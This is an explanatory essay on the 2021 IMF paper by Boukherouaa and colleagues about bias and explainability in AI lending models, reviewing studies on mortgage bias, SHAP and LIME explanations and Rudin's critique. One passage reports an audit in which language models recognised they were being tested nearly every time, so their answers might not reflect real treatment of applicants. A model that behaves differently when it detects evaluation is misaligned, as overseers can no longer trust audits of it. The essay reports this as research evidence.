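# El Bachir Boukherouaa on bias and explainability of AI in financial services

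## The 2021 IMF paper and the lending models it discusses

El Bachir Boukherouaa is a specialist in data and artificial intelligence who has worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2021, he and Ghiath Shabsigh led a team of IMF staff that wrote *Powering the Digital Economy*, a survey of how banks, investment firms and public authorities were using AI and what could go wrong. Among other risks, they warned that a computer model used to help decide on loans can discriminate against some groups of people, and that often nobody can explain why it produced a particular result.

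Boukherouaa and colleagues published the paper on 22 October 2021 as IMF Departmental Paper 2021/024, a joint product of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department and the Information Technology Department. According to the title page, Boukherouaa and Shabsigh prepared the paper in collaboration with six IMF colleagues. The paper carries a notice at the front that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management.

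Quoting the paper as Boukherouaa's personal opinion would also be a mistake, because its eight authors did not mark who wrote which passage. The AI Summit's *EL Bachir Boukherouaa*, a speaker's biography for conference sessions in December 2023, gives his post as chief of the Data and Economics Division in the IMF's IT Department and lists him as co-author of this paper and a later one on generative AI. He may have held a different post in 2021.

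### How a lender scores an applicant

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much and at what price. In manual underwriting, a person reviews the applicant's income, debts, savings, payment history and, for a mortgage, the size of the down payment. Credit scoring reduces much of this information to a number. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending* describes scoring as a tool for evaluating a prospective borrower's creditworthiness. Lenders had used it for decades on some consumer loans before it became common in mortgages.

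A credit-scoring model starts from past loans. For each one the lender has the borrower's details at the time and knows whether the borrower repaid. These past examples are the training data. In the traditional approach a statistician chooses the inputs and fixes the shape of the formula beforehand, and the computer works out only the weights (w):

z = w₀ + w₁ × (debt ÷ income) + w₂ × (number of late payments) + …

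A standard function, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns z into an estimated probability of default between 0 and 1. If the probability is above some cut-off, the lender refuses the loan or charges more for it. Each weight is the same for everybody, so one more late payment adds w₂ to z whatever the applicant's income. Anyone who has the list of weights can see how much each item counted.

Nobody specifies the form of a machine-learning model's formula in advance. In an annex, Boukherouaa and colleagues explain this by distinguishing fitting from learning. If the modeller knows the form of the relationship but not its parameters, only the parameters need to be fitted. If the form is unknown, or no formula exists, the program has to learn the whole mapping from inputs to outcomes.

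*Consumer Credit Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Khandani, Kim and Lo, 2010) illustrates a decision tree with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and cut-offs that the algorithm finds in the data. When x₁ is below L₁, the tree predicts a bad outcome if x₂ is below L₂ and a good one otherwise. If x₁ is time in the current job and x₂ is savings, the tree rates a newcomer with little savings as a bad risk and a newcomer with plenty as a good one. It may treat savings quite differently for someone who has held the same job for ten years. The simple weighted sum above cannot represent a rule like that unless someone adds it by hand.

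The annex also describes the drawbacks of this freedom. A model can match its training data so closely that it performs poorly on people outside that data, a problem called overfitting. The second drawback, which takes up much of the rest of the debate, is that many models are hard to interpret. A single decision tree is easy to read, but many systems combine hundreds of trees or use neural networks. These systems are called black boxes because their users cannot follow how an input leads to an output.

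### A review of other people's work

The authors promise a "nontechnical background" and provide one. They reviewed existing work and organized it by type of risk, without collecting loan records, running experiments or testing models. They usually cite a source for each claim, so a claim in the paper is about as strong as the work it cites. Some of the most relevant work is in the reference list but isn't used in the text. *Predictably Unequal?* (2020), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, is about the effects of machine learning on credit markets, yet neither the passage on bias nor the one on underwriting cites it.

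The six headings in the chapter on risks are embedded bias, explainability, cybersecurity, data privacy, robustness and financial stability. Embedded bias is systematic and unfair discrimination by a computer system against some people or groups. Explainability is the ability to show how the inputs produced a model's overall behaviour or a single decision. Robustness is whether a model still works when conditions change suddenly, as they did in the pandemic. Bias and explainability together fill less than half of the chapter's six pages, which partly explains why some of the arguments are so brief.

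A table in the second annex groups the same risks by source. Under "data" it lists quality and availability, privacy, and embedded bias. Under "algorithm" it lists robustness of performance, explainability, privacy, embedded bias, and the governance of development. Bias appears under both headings, so a lender that corrects only its records, or only the way it builds its model, may still discriminate.

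Explainability appears only under "algorithm", as though opacity came entirely from the mathematics. But one of the main text's three reasons for calling models black boxes is that their input signals may be unknown, which looks like a problem of data at least as much as of algorithms.

### The promised benefits, checked at the source

The paper makes the case for AI in underwriting in Box 3, which takes up half a page. According to the box, AI helps lenders decide faster and better predict who will default or repay early. Lenders can draw on social, location and internet data, and can score a person with no credit history from a "digital footprint" of social media activity, bill payments and searches. Automated evaluation is also cheap enough to make small loans worthwhile. The box draws on particular studies with measurable results to claim that machine learning cuts banks' losses on delinquent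 customers by "up to 25 percent" and that automated underwriting leads to higher approval rates for underserved applicants.

The figure for losses comes from Khandani, Kim and Lo, whom the paper cites as "Khandani, Adlar, and Lo" (Adlar is Kim's first name). They estimate savings of 6% to 25% of total losses in their abstract and 6% to 23% in their conclusion. Box 3 gives only the top of the range.

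The savings are also simulated. The three researchers had transactions, account balances and credit-bureau files for a sample of one large bank's customers, from January 2005 to April 2009. They trained decision trees to predict which credit-card accounts would fall 90 days or more behind, and then calculated what the bank would have gained by cancelling the unused credit of everyone above a risk threshold. A defaulter whom the model catches can run up no more debt. A good customer whom it flags by mistake is assumed to close the account, and the bank loses the profit. In symbols:

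savings = C × (D − B) − F × B × P

Here C is the number of defaulters caught, F the number of good customers wrongly flagged, B the ordinary balance, D the balance at default, and P the profit on a good customer as a share of the balance.

In the study's results for December 2008, 257 of every 10,000 accounts fell 90 days behind in the following three months. The model caught 213 of them and wrongly flagged 106 good accounts. If each balance is $1,000 and grows by 30% before default, the bank saves $63,900 (213 × $300) on the accounts it correctly flags. It gives up about $14,400 in profit on the good ones, using the 13.6% profit implied by the study's assumptions of a 5% margin and three years of repayment. The net gain of about $49,500 is 15% of the $334,100 that the 257 defaulters would otherwise have cost. This saving depends a good deal on how fast people in trouble run up their cards.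 If balances grow by only 20% before default, which the researchers also treat as plausible, it falls to 9%.

The study covered people who already had cards, not applicants, which is a bigger problem for a claim about underwriting than the size of the number. The calculation also uses a lender that takes no action on credit risk as its baseline, whereas the comparison relevant to a bank is with the credit score it already uses. Khandani and colleagues plotted their forecasts against a standard bureau score and found large differences, but they say the plot is not a conclusive test of which predicts better. Their simulation is cautious in that it probably overstates the cost of mistakes, since most good customers would not close their accounts over a lower limit.

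The claim about approval rates comes from a study of American mortgages. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. They buy only loans that meet certain standards, so they influence who gets a loan (Duke University, 2021). In 1995 Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, a program that uses a statistical model of past mortgages to rate applications "accept" or "caution". Gates, Perry and Zorn tested the program in the 2002 article that Box 3 cites. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reprints the study's design and main figures.

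The test used nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994, which Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable-housing initiative with one major lender. Human underwriters had already rated them. The researchers ran the same loans through the 1995 and 2000 versions of the program and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. Adding up the groups in the chart that Gates and colleagues reprint gives these totals:

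| Who rated the loans | Share rated "accept" | Delinquency among accepted loans (sample average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 52% | 1.0 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 45% | 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87% | 0.7 |

The human ratings were almost no use here because the loans that people accepted went bad about as often as the average loan in the sample. The 1995 program chose much safer loans but accepted fewer than the humans did. Only the 2000 version had the higher approval rate claimed, and by a wide margin.

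It is unclear how far this result generalizes, because the sample excludes applicants whom lenders rejected. Gates and colleagues partly address this gap with the conventional mortgage applications that Loan Prospector evaluated in 2002. The 1995 version of the program would have accepted 51.8% of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83.4%, compared with 90.3% of other households. But this exercise compares versions of the program with one another, not with human underwriters.

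Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which owned the program and had assured a US senator in 1996 that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* described the 2002 article as potentially pivotal for new class-action lawsuits against Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. Box 3 omits these facts, which do not make the figures wrong but which a reader would want to know.

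A later study of the same program, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024), found that adopting Loan Prospector raised the share of lending at high loan-to-income ratios by around 30%, and that places exposed to its first adopters had an early housing boom. Some of the wider access probably came from letting people borrow more against their incomes, and house prices rose with it. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that minority applicants are still less likely than white applicants to get approval from automated systems that do not use race.

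Both studies are useful, but neither tests the main subject of Box 3. Khandani and colleagues applied machine learning to people who already had credit. Gates and colleagues studied lending decisions, but they compared human judgement with a statistical program from the 1990s. A direct test would compare a machine-learning model with a traditional score on the same new applicants.

### Welcome AI, and watch it closely

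Boukherouaa and colleagues end Box 3 by advising lenders and supervisors (the public authorities that oversee banks) to take care with these models and build robust ways to validate and monitor them. More generally, they conclude that regulators should "broadly welcome" AI in finance while recruiting expertise, strengthening their institutions and educating consumers. They acknowledge that users, developers and regulators do not yet understand the full extent of the technology's strengths and weaknesses, but they treat this as a reason for closer oversight, not for holding the technology back.

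On 29 October 2021, a week after the paper was published, Tobias Adrian, then head of the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, spoke at a workshop on AI and finance. In the speech, *AI and Regtech*, Adrian (2021) described much the same benefits as the paper, named embedded bias and opaque outcomes among the risks, and repeated the advice to welcome AI broadly. The IMF's page for the speech links to the paper. Adrian also went further than the paper by raising the possibility of a closed loop in which AI applications grant credit, manage risk, check compliance and carry out supervision by communicating directly with one another.

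Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the IMF, followed on 10 November with *Opening Remarks by Deputy Managing Director Bo Li* (Li 2021), which presented AI as one of three recent strands of IMF work, alongside data policy and cyber risk. Li listed opacity and bias among the dangers of AI and said the full extent of its strengths and weaknesses was not yet clear. There is a similar statement on the paper's last page.

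## How lending models become biased, and what loan data show

Boukherouaa and colleagues define embedded bias as discrimination that is both systematic and unfair, a definition they take from a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. A single mishandled application would not count, because it is not systematic. A lender that charges more to people who are more likely to default discriminates systematically, but many people would call that fair. Boukherouaa and colleagues do not say where unfairness begins, which makes much of the evidence on lending hard to judge.

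A footnote distinguishes embedded bias from statistical bias, the difference between an estimator's average value and the true value. A model can have either without the other. Suppose borrowers in one district default more often because earlier lenders overcharged them. A model that predicts their default rate exactly has no statistical bias, but a borrower it turns down might reasonably call it unfair.

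### Where the bias comes from

According to the paper, bias can enter through training data that are incomplete or unrepresentative, through data that record past prejudice, or through the people who design the model.

On unrepresentative data, the authors rely on Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, who describe a problem they call uncertainty bias. Suppose that two groups of borrowers both repay 95% of the time. The lender has to estimate this rate from past loans, so it calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such samples. It is cautious, and approves an applicant only if the low end of the range is at least 90%. With n past borrowers from the applicant's group, and an estimate that comes out at exactly 95%, the usual approximation is:

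low end = 0.95 − 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ n)

With 500 past borrowers, the low end is about 93% and the lender approves, but with 50 it is about 89% and the lender refuses. The people in the smaller group are just as good a risk, but the lender has less evidence about them. Under this formula, a group needs about 73 past borrowers before its members get loans.

Goodman and Flaxman simulated a lender of this kind with repeated samples of 500 people, varying the share who were non-white. They used a logistic regression, the weighted-sum model that traditional credit scores use. White applicants always got credit, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population, or 150 people in a sample. That threshold is about twice the 73 above, probably because a logistic regression normally puts its interval around z, the weighted sum, before converting it to a probability.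 This method gives a threshold of about 145 people, or 29% of the sample.

Boukherouaa and colleagues write that loan-approval algorithms favour better-represented groups because predictions about them are less uncertain. They leave out a second condition that Goodman and Flaxman include, which is that the algorithm is risk-averse and favours predictions it can make with more confidence. A lender that looked only at the estimate, and not at its uncertainty, would treat better-represented and less-represented groups alike on average. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, either from race or from something correlated with it.

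The simulated samples were random and included each group in proportion to its share of the population, so "unrepresentative" is a slightly misleading word for the problem. A small minority will be small in any representative sample. To fix this, a lender would have to collect extra records on the smaller group, as public-health researchers sometimes do. Otherwise the gap can grow, since a lender that keeps learning from its own loans gathers more and more records on the people it already favours.

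The paper's example of data that record past prejudice is Amazon's internal recruiting tool, which learned from past hiring decisions that had favoured men and penalized any résumé containing the word "women". This is the only concrete case in the passage on bias, and it is not about lending. A credit-scoring model usually learns from whether borrowers repaid, not from whether a loan officer approved them. Past prejudice can still affect the model, though less directly, through loan officers' decisions about who got a loan and at what price. A lender that trained a model to copy its underwriters' approvals would have much the same problem as Amazon.

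Removing race from the inputs doesn't solve the problem. Goodman and Flaxman point out that if a region has many low-income or minority residents, a model that uses location will in effect use income and race as well. But removing everything correlated with race may make the model almost useless, because a postcode can indicate race and also provide legitimate information about default. In very large data sets, it may be impossible to find all the correlations.

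The paper offers least on how designers can bias a model. The authors say that psychological, social, emotional and cultural factors can influence which features a researcher includes and how the researcher responds to the model's outputs during training, but they give no example from a lender or anyone else.

### The argument that algorithms are fairer than people

The authors also argue, citing Sandra Mayson as well as Jake Silberg and James Manyika, that machine learning can reduce human bias because it removes irrational judgements that come from interpreting data subjectively. Citing Silberg and Manyika again, they add that people can scrutinize an algorithm's decisions more closely than an individual's, even when the algorithm is a black box.

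I̶n̶ practice this second point is persuasive for one kind of scrutiny.

An auditor can submit the same application to a model thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which nobody could do with a loan officer. It is harder to find out why the model treated two applications differently, and Boukherouaa and coauthors warn that opaque models can hide biased data. Whether an algorithm reduces bias also depends on what it replaces, and checking that requires loan records.

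### What mortgage records show about machine learning

The most relevant evidence comes from the study that the paper lists but never uses. The published version, *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), examines who gains when a mortgage lender moves from a traditional model to machine learning. Their short summary, also titled *Predictably unequal?*, gives the design and main numbers.

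The researchers used data on about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default with a traditional logistic model and with machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees, then compared the predictions for each borrower. About 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers looked less risky under machine learning than under the traditional model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

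Fuster and colleagues then put these predictions into a simple model of a competitive credit market. In that model, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups. It also allowed some people in disadvantaged groups who would otherwise have gone without a mortgage to get one. So Box 3's claim about underserved applicants could be true of access to loans even as the gap in interest rates widens.

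There are two ways this could happen without race among the inputs. The model might work out race from other details, which the researchers call triangulation. Or it might simply fit the relationship between the inputs and default more closely, because it is more flexible. They attribute the changes mainly to flexibility. A small example with invented numbers shows how that works, assuming equal numbers of borrowers at each of three evenly spaced incomes:

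| Income | Actual default rate | Straight-line model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| Middle | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| High | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The flexible model predicts lower risk for middle-income borrowers and higher risk for everyone else. If one racial group has more members with low incomes and fewer with middle incomes, fewer of them will benefit from the change, even though the model has no information about race.

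This mechanism does not fit any of the paper's three sources of bias, because it can occur even when the data are complete and unprejudiced and no designer makes a biased choice. It is debatable whether the result is embedded bias, and more accurate predictions would not settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks borrowers should pay according to their risk could see the flexible model as fairer, because it measures risk better. Someone who traces the difference in incomes to past discrimination could reply that the model harms the victims of that discrimination again by charging them more.

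The study uses a hypothetical lender and records only of mortgages that real lenders made. It therefore shows how changing the model would affect a large group of borrowers, but not how any lender using machine learning has treated its applicants.

### When automation narrowed the gap

In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that automation reduced racial disparities in lending under the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government supported small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which businesses to serve, but the government guaranteed every loan in full and set its size as a percentage of payroll. Lenders therefore had no reason to reject a business over the risk that it wouldn't repay.

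Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by fintech lenders, the most automated group, and 3.3% of those made by small banks. This comparison alone is weak evidence of automation's effect, because the two kinds of lender differ in many other ways. Some smaller banks automated their processing during the program. Their share of loans to Black-owned businesses, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. With detailed controls for the loan and the business, the effect was 4.3 points.

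Cost explains part of this. Automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans and could reach places without branches, and both helped Black-owned businesses. But automation had a larger effect in areas with more racial animus, which the researchers measured using data that included racially biased Google searches and tests of bias. This suggests that automation also gave staff fewer opportunities to discriminate.

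The best evidence for that comes from about 280,000 completed applications on Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them to banks and fintech lenders more or less at random. Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan from a conventional lender that received their application, but there was no such gap at fintech lenders.

Howell and colleagues tested automated processing, such as checking payroll documents, not credit scoring. Their results support the argument that taking people out of a decision can reduce bias, but cannot show what happens when a model has to predict default. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents and supplied some of the data.

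In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. For mortgages securitized through the government-sponsored companies, the gap was about the same at fintech lenders as at other lenders. For mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the gap was smaller at fintech lenders on loans made in 2009–2015 and on refinancing loans made in 2018–2019.

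All of this research relies on incomplete data. Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so researchers can check a model's predictions only for people who got loans. Many records also lack the borrower's race. Howell and colleagues predicted it from the owner's name and location, and confirmed that their results held among borrowers who had stated their race. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) uses unusually full records of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including denied ones, from a lender that approves and prices loans without human intervention. Even there, the researchers had to estimate race and had repayment records only for funded loans. A disparity in such data is a reason to investigate, but identifying the cause requires a comparison like the random routing on Lendio.

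### Generative AI and loan files that differ only in race

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa (2023) argued that generative AI could make embedded bias worse, mainly because of its training data. A lender can try to reduce bias in an ordinary model by selecting its training examples, but this is much harder with large language models, which learn from a vast range of online text that contains human prejudices. The way a model builds its answer piece by piece from probabilities may also add bias, as may the wording of the user's prompt. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa also expect website owners to shape their pages to influence what models learn, as owners already do to rank higher in search engines.

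Shabsigh and Boukherouaa focused more on client profiles, suspicious-transaction screening and customer-service chatbots than on loan approvals. They warned that relying too much on generated profiles could lead to discriminatory assessments. Like the 2021 paper, their note contains no test of its own.

Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang later ran such a test for a 2024 working paper, giving language models real mortgage applications and varying only the applicant's race. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also reports differences in recommended mortgage rates when the prompt states the applicant's race, though these were generally smaller with a fuller prompt. Both results support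 the note's point about prompts, although in these studies the changes to the prompt reduced bias.

A later and much larger audit makes the evidence less clear. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. They were checking an earlier finding that, in charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. The new audit again found the advantage in ratings, at about half its earlier size. For rankings of loan applicants, the test was not precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one.

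The models favoured the first candidate listed, and this effect was at least as large as any demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. The models also identified transparent audits nearly every time. This weakens the argument that algorithms are easy to inspect, because if a model detects a test, its answers may not show how it would treat a real applicant.

For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), researchers built 1,500 pairs of mortgage files with matching credit scores, incomes and other risk details but names associated with Black or White Americans. They found bias inside the models that did not appear in the decisions, so an audit of approvals alone would miss it.

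Bias can also enter before the lending decision. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, researchers added incoming transfers to bank statements and varied the sender's name. Seven models classified transfers from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases. For other names, the rate was 58.3 percentage points higher on average, and the researchers' own agent reduced this gap only to 33.1 points. A lender might then ask some applicants for extra paperwork because of a sender's name, even if names played no part in the final decision.

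Shabsigh and Boukherouaa feared that models would learn this kind of association from online text, though the test does not show whether it came from particular training data. Testing their larger claim, that generative AI makes bias worse, would require running the same loan files through a language model and a conventional credit-scoring model to see which produces the larger unjustified gap.

### Bias as an operational risk

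Boukherouaa and colleagues propose treating bias as part of operational risk, the category banks use for losses from failed processes, people and systems. They say lenders that make significant use of AI should have plans to detect and reduce bias. These could include assurances that the algorithm does not systematically produce biased decisions, disclosure of data sources, monitoring tools, and an explanation of how the lender will comply with anti-discrimination rules. They also favour broader ethical frameworks, such as the principles the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019.

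This advice is practical because banks already have staff and procedures for operational risk. But it does not specify how to measure bias or how large a gap is acceptable. It also treats discrimination as a risk to the lender, so a lender's incentive to act depends heavily on what the law punishes.

In the United States, the key question is whether a lender breaks the law by using a rule that never mentions race but puts one racial group at a disadvantage, an effect known as disparate impact. Bartlett and colleagues say fair-lending law prohibits such effects when they come from characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness. Courts have limited the justifications lenders can offer. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* cites a 2008 decision in Massachusetts, Miller v. Countrywide, in which the court rejected the argument that competitive "market forces" justified worse loan terms for African American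 borrowers.

Federal policy moved away from this approach in 2025. In April, an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that liability from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

States can still bring their own cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact, and that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. Like the postcode in Goodman and Flaxman's discussion, a college's default rate may help predict repayment and also reflect race. The settlement required Earnest to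 conduct fair-lending tests and set up internal controls for its models, which is close to what Boukherouaa and colleagues had advised lenders to do voluntarily.

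## Black-box models and the trade-off between accuracy and explainability

A lender can discover that its model disadvantages a group without knowing how the model works. Correcting the problem is harder because it requires finding out which inputs cause it. Boukherouaa and colleagues take their definition of explainability from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking supervisor. It covers both single decisions and a model's overall behaviour. A bank may know that late payments generally raise predicted risk more than debt does, and still be unable to tell a particular applicant why it rejected their application.

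### What makes a model opaque

The authors give three reasons why people call machine-learning models black boxes: the models are complicated, their input signals may be unknown, and many are ensembles (combinations of several models). One model can have all three problems. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) describe a credit-scoring model that a technology company built for their study. It combined five models, each made up of many decision trees, and used 1,306 inputs, 962 of which were generated by software, so nobody could work out how all the trees together affected an applicant.

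This list omits secrecy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) also counts proprietary formulas as black boxes. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor may therefore be unable to explain even a simple model.

Boukherouaa and colleagues warn that opacity can hide unsuitable modelling techniques and wrong decisions as well as biased data. Suppose a bank's records show an income of zero whenever a customer left that field blank. If the model is a weighted sum, an analyst might notice that the weight on income looks odd. In a large ensemble, the error could go unnoticed, and the bank would keep refusing people who had skipped the question.

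Citing a 2021 work by Christoph Molnar, the authors add that better explanations might help outsiders manipulate a model. This hurts the lender only when the input they change is correlated with repayment but doesn't cause it. An applicant who pays off card debt after learning that it lowers the score becomes a safer borrower. But Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, cite research on online lenders in which details such as an applicant's email provider could predict default at least as well as a credit-bureau score. An applicant who knew this could quickly open a new email account without becoming any more likely to repay.

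### Five kinds of explanation

In Box 7 of the paper, the authors list five ways to explain a model. The most direct is to choose a model that people can read from the start, such as a linear model or a single decision tree. They note that this may limit accuracy.

The other methods are for models that people cannot interpret. In model inspection, developers change the variables and see how much the output changes. This can reveal unintended bias before launch but is of limited use once the model is running. In a global explanation, developers train an interpretable model to imitate the black box, which still makes the decisions. The authors acknowledge that the imitation is not guaranteed to match the black box closely.

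Rudin makes this point much more strongly. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and its users cannot tell when. An explanation can also reproduce the original model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation that used race could reproduce many of the predictions, and would wrongly suggest that the original model used race too.

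Box 7 also covers explanations of individual predictions and gives two examples, LIME and Shapley values. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and runs them through the black box. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum describe the model's behaviour only for similar applicants.

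The last entry in the box is a broader family of methods that repeatedly change a model's inputs and learn from how the output responds. LIME works in much the same way, so the categories overlap. The authors mention no drawback for either, but many credit inputs are related, and changing them separately can produce impossible profiles, such as a person whose average card use over the past year is higher than their maximum.

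### A Shapley value, step by step

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In a model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Suppose a model estimates a 4% risk of default for an applicant with an adequate income and no missed payments. The risk is 6% with a low income, 10% with a missed payment and 20% with both. Shapley values divide the 16-point rise from 4% to 20% between the low income and the missed payment.

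The answer depends on which input comes first, so the method tries every order and takes the average:

| Order of adding the inputs | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 2 points (4% to 6%) | 14 points (6% to 20%) |
| Missed payment first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 6 points (4% to 10%) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 6 points | 10 points |

The two values sum to exactly 16 points. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so lenders use software to approximate the average for real models. The best-known package is SHAP.

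These values are easy to misread as the amount the risk would fall without each problem. The missed payment has a value of 10 points, but without it the applicant's risk would fall by 14 points, from 20% to 6%. Income has a value of 6 points, but a better income would lower the risk by 10. The values are smaller because the two problems together add 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits those 8 points evenly between them.

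The values also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Compared with a person who has a missed payment but an adequate income, the same applicant is 10 points riskier, entirely because of low income. The main reason changes from the missed payment to income, although the applicant and the model are the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports the same effect in scoring models built from many decision trees, where the leading factor depended on which credit profiles the researchers used for comparison.

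### Testing the tools on lending models

Blattner and Spiess tested explanation tools for FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. The researchers trained models on the credit-bureau records of people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012, and treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as rejected. Tools from five companies and four open-source versions each identified the four inputs most responsible for the rejection of each of 3,000 applicants.

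Nobody knows the true answer for a complex model, so the researchers used indirect tests. They looked for other applicants with very similar values on the four named inputs. If those inputs really explain the rejection, the model should reject most of these lookalikes too. They also changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The averages for the complex models were:

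| How the tool chose four inputs | Lookalikes the model accepts | Change in predicted risk | Applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The SHAP tools in the table listed only inputs that had pushed the risk up. Two others ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign, so they could list a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. The model accepted between 15% and 24% of the lookalikes they found. Two of the three LIME versions also ignored the sign, which may partly explain their poor results. A lender could choose a respected method and still get bad explanations because of how it sorts the results.

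Rudin is right that such explanations are not faithful copies of the model, but a drop from 33% to 4% means the better ones contain a good deal of information. They don't, however, offer an easy way to reverse the decision. Even with the best tools, changing all four inputs got only about one in eight applicants accepted. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each has little weight and many move together, so the full effect appears only when related inputs change together. This is discouraging for honest applicants, but it also suggests few people could game such a model by altering a handful of details.

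The study has limits. The researchers tuned their models less than a lender would, and the data provider had masked some input names. They could compare the tools with one another and with random choice, but could not say whether any tool had found the true reasons.

### Flexibility does not guarantee accuracy

Boukherouaa and colleagues say that there is generally a trade-off between a model's flexibility and its explainability. They define flexibility as the capacity to approximate different functions, which is directly related to the number of parameters. This trade-off holds almost by definition, since a longer formula is harder to read. They also say that machine-learning models are more flexible and accurate but less explainable, while linear models are easy to interpret but less accurate. The claim about accuracy is empirical and could be false for a particular set of loans. Elsewhere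 in the paper they put it more carefully, writing that machine learning "usually" or "often" forecasts better.

Their annex on overfitting explains why a more complex model may predict less well. Suppose a lender's records include only three borrowers who were self-employed, under 25 and new to the area, and all three repaid. A model with enough parameters can learn that such people never default, and may be badly wrong about the fourth. A simpler model that leaves out this combination fits the past data less closely but may predict better. The annex calls this the bias-variance trade-off, and notes that a researcher may prefer the model that does worse on the training data if it performs well on new data. Developers check for overfitting by testing the model on past loans that were kept out of its training data.

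Testing a model on loans set aside from the same years as its training data cannot show how it will perform when conditions change. In their section on robustness, the authors describe how US credit scores improved during the acute phase of the pandemic despite record job losses and rising defaults. Temporary relief measures had made borrowers look healthier than they were, and the algorithms had not learned to allow for this. But the example doesn't show that flexible models cope worse than linear ones, because a linear model using the same payment records would probably have made the same mistake.

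### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When data come in tables with meaningful columns, as credit data usually do, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the inputs are properly prepared. Rudin also points out that a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows a smooth trade-off between the two qualities, was not based on data.

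Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with them. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team could interpret the results, which let them correct the data and discard false assumptions, and this improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse, meaning they used few terms.

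In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and co-authors concede that accuracy almost always falls as a model becomes sparser, particularly when the model is extremely small. This concession is substantial for lending, because the models most applicants could follow are short lists of factors.

### How large the gap is on credit data

The best reply to Rudin comes from measurements on loan records. Most comparisons use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

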